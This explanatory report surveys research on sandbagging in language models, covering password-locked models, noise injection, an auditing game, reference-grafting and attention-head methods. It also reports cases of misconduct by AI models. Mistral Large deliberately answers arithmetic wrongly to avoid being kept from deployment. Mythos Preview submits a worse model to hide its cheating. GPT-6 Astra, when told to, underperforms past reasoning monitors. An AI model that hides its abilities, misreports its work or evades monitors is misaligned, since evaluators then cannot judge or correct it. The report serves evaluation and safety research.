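Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to mark answers right or wrong. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and explaining mistakes, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward. When such training fails, an evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or has it but never shows it.

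Hofstätter and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to the summary by Le, Tan and Williams-King in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked when the hidden ability was writing programs. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

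### Adding noise

Fine-tuning requires correct answers to train on. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that does not need them. The evaluator adds small random numbers to a model's weights and repeats the test. This should lower an honest model's score. In a model built to underperform, the noise may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the ability, in which case the score rises.

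They tried 100 strengths of noise with five random patterns each and divided the best score by the original one. This improvement ratio averaged between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models that researchers had instructed or trained to underperform. An honest model's ratio can exceed 1 because the best of 500 noisy scores will often be slightly higher by chance. A simple classifier given only the ratios labelled 96.2% of cases correctly, on average, for models left out of its training.

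The most realistic case involved Mistral Large. Its instructions asked for maximum performance, but while looking through files it found a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It answered 67% of 30 school word problems correctly, and wrote in its reasoning that it would give a wrong answer to stay within the safe range. Two of the noisy versions got all 30 right and no longer mentioned the note. If noise had only changed which problems the model solved, leaving it a two-thirds chance on each, about one version in 190,000 would have got a perfect score, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

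A high ratio shows that a model has hidden ability, but not how much. Suppose a model's true ability is 85% and noise raises its score from 5% to 25%. The ratio is 5, but the method has recovered only 20 of the 80 hidden percentage points.

### A blinded test with honest models

An evaluator of a real model doesn't know in advance whether it is hiding anything. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, reproduced that uncertainty at the UK's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. A second team of three or four people had to identify those two without knowing how the first team had trained any of the five. For comparison, they had a small model they knew was honest.

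The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. After each phase, they stated how confident they were that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Underperforming? | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
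| Oak | Yes, on security tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model out of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Guessing by coin toss would give two and a half correct answers on average. At the end of the first phase, the auditors wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. They may have overstated their confidence, because the rules rewarded high confidence figures, but the false alarms are striking. Yew was functionally a copy of the honest comparison model. The auditors expected something more capable, so they found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% as suspiciously close to half.

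Trying different prompts also misled the auditors, because honest models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, sometimes in response to irrelevant text such as Bible verses. Probes, the classifiers that read a model's internal activity, flagged Cedar, but they also wrongly flagged other models, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test was the most useful method. It raised Cedar's scores above its password scores, so the auditors changed their minds. They ran out of time to train Oak on a security task, but when Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, its score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed it. Training on other kinds of task had revealed nothing about Oak, so an evaluator who suspects underperformance on one kind of task needs to train the model on a demonstration of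 that kind.

Honest models also improved with training. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. False alarms like these become a serious problem if sandbagging is rare. Suppose five models in a hundred deliberately underperform, and a test flags all five but also flags a fifth of the honest ones. Of the 24 models flagged, 19 will be honest.

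Taylor and colleagues recommend training models to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. If a developer only needs to know how dangerous a model could be, they can fine-tune it on the test and use the higher score. Detection still matters to a developer deciding whether to trust the model in other work.

The team also retested noise injection after the game. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant but too small and irregular to identify a sandbagging model. In models merely told to underperform, the team had seen ratios of about 2.

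### Restoring a model's honest state

In August 2026, Le and colleagues overturned the earlier conclusion about activation steering, at least for multiple-choice questions. A model processes text in layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. They recorded this activity in password-locked models, both when the models answered honestly and when they underperformed. The average difference between the two defines a direction, and the model's state has a position along it. Their method, reference-grafting, sets that position to its honest value at five layers and changes nothing else.

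This method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on school science questions in eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%, and noise recovered at most 3%. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find the direction.

The experiments also suggest why earlier attempts at steering failed. In one small model, the position was about −28 when the model underperformed and +68 when it was honest. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached roughly +31, then rose steeply. Steering that stopped short of that point would barely raise accuracy, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability.

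Reference-grafting has an advantage over fine-tuning as evidence of latent capability. It writes the same few values whatever the question, so it can't supply the answers. Moving the state in a random direction recovered no performance. A large improvement must therefore come from something the model already had.

It worked less consistently on programming, recovering at least 92% of the hidden performance in three models specialised for code but only 39% in a general one. Le and colleagues also tried it on a harder type of model built to hide its abilities, taken from *The Elicitation Game*. It seemed to recover 89% when they scored only the choice of answer, but much of the model's text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers cut the figure to 35%. On their own version of that model, even fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth.

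*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) took a related approach in November. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. The team looked for heads whose activity became less connected to that of related heads when a model underperformed, and trained small adjustments to those heads alone. They tested the method on two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*.

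| Method | Accuracy, base model | Accuracy, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 15.6% | 15.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Adjusted attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |

The method that needed the fewest resources did at least as well as the new one. Fine-tuning did badly, although it had nearly always succeeded in Le and colleagues' tests. It may have had too few demonstrations, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning on these two models would have badly underestimated them, so it makes sense to try several methods and keep the highest score.

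### From built models to real ones

Apart from cases like Mistral Large's, all these recovery rates come from models that researchers built to hide what they can do. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. These built models follow a simple rule, which researchers usually add in a short final round of training. In a small experiment with a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked throughout their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though still only a small number. They had also trained most of their models to be good at the task before locking them, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover.

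Real sandbagging might be easier to catch in one respect. A model that hasn't been trained to underperform may have to work out when and how to do it, and its written reasoning can reveal the sandbagging, as Mistral Large's did. The models built to underperform in the auditing game didn't need to reason about it.

Le and colleagues' method also needs examples of honest behaviour. These can come from a harmless subject, since a direction found with school science questions brought out hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. But a direction taken from models told to underperform recovered about 0% in models trained to underperform. An evaluator would therefore need honest examples from a model that underperforms for the same reason, without knowing that reason. When the researchers did not use the password, they recovered only about 28%.

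Fine-tuning may reveal an ability or add one, and researchers disagree about which of these reinforcement learning does. In the auditing game, one demonstration brought most models close to a perfect record at noughts and crosses. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could copy the moves it had seen. Training raised Oak's score on security tasks by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain from training did not come from the hidden ability. An evaluator testing a real model would have no password for comparison and would see only the 35-point gain.

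Giving the same training to an honest model of similar strength would roughly correct for what the training teaches. If the honest model gains 10 points and the suspect model gains 35, the other 25 need an explanation. For a model whose weights are public, the higher score is the relevant one whether the skill was hidden or taught. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, the distinction matters, because the model could use a hidden skill today but would not have a taught one until somebody trained it.

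### What developers have found in released models

Researchers have seen released models underperform without being told to, but mostly in scenarios designed to give them a reason to. The test in which Mistral Large underperformed was adapted from one by Meinke and colleagues. According to Tice and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 also underperformed in the original.

Anthropic has looked for sandbagging in the records of its ordinary capability tests. According to *Sandbagging*, part of an independent summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, another Claude model graded 1,000 transcripts for signs such as refusals and deliberate mistakes. 597 of the transcripts came from a version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, which Anthropic used for the biology tests so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for inability. The summary's overview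 mentions one case of apparent deliberate underperformance, in which Mythos Preview used leaked answers to train some unfairly accurate models, then submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. It was hiding its cheating rather than a dangerous skill, but its submission still understated what it had achieved.

Anthropic reported that its monitoring found no sandbagging in a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the monitoring works. If a grader that catches every case finds none in 1,000 transcripts, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. If the grader catches only one case in ten, the rate could be as high as 3%. The auditors who cleared Cedar had read its transcripts closely, so a transcript review that finds no sandbagging is weaker evidence than a fine-tuning test that produces no unexpected gain.

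OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to evade monitors that read its reasoning, could underperform in tests without being caught. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes the company's conclusion that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The tests don't show that Astra hides underperformance without being told to. Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is already sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. His worry is informed, though it isn't a measurement, and the monitors' poor results make it hard to dismiss.

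A developer can also deliberately make a model perform below its ability. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 disclosed new safeguards that made the model less effective at helping to develop rival advanced models. Users would not be able to see these safeguards, unlike those for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic later revised them. While the original safeguards were in force, an outside evaluator testing Fable 5 on that kind of work could not have told from a poor answer whether the model had reached its limit or the safeguards had reduced its performance.
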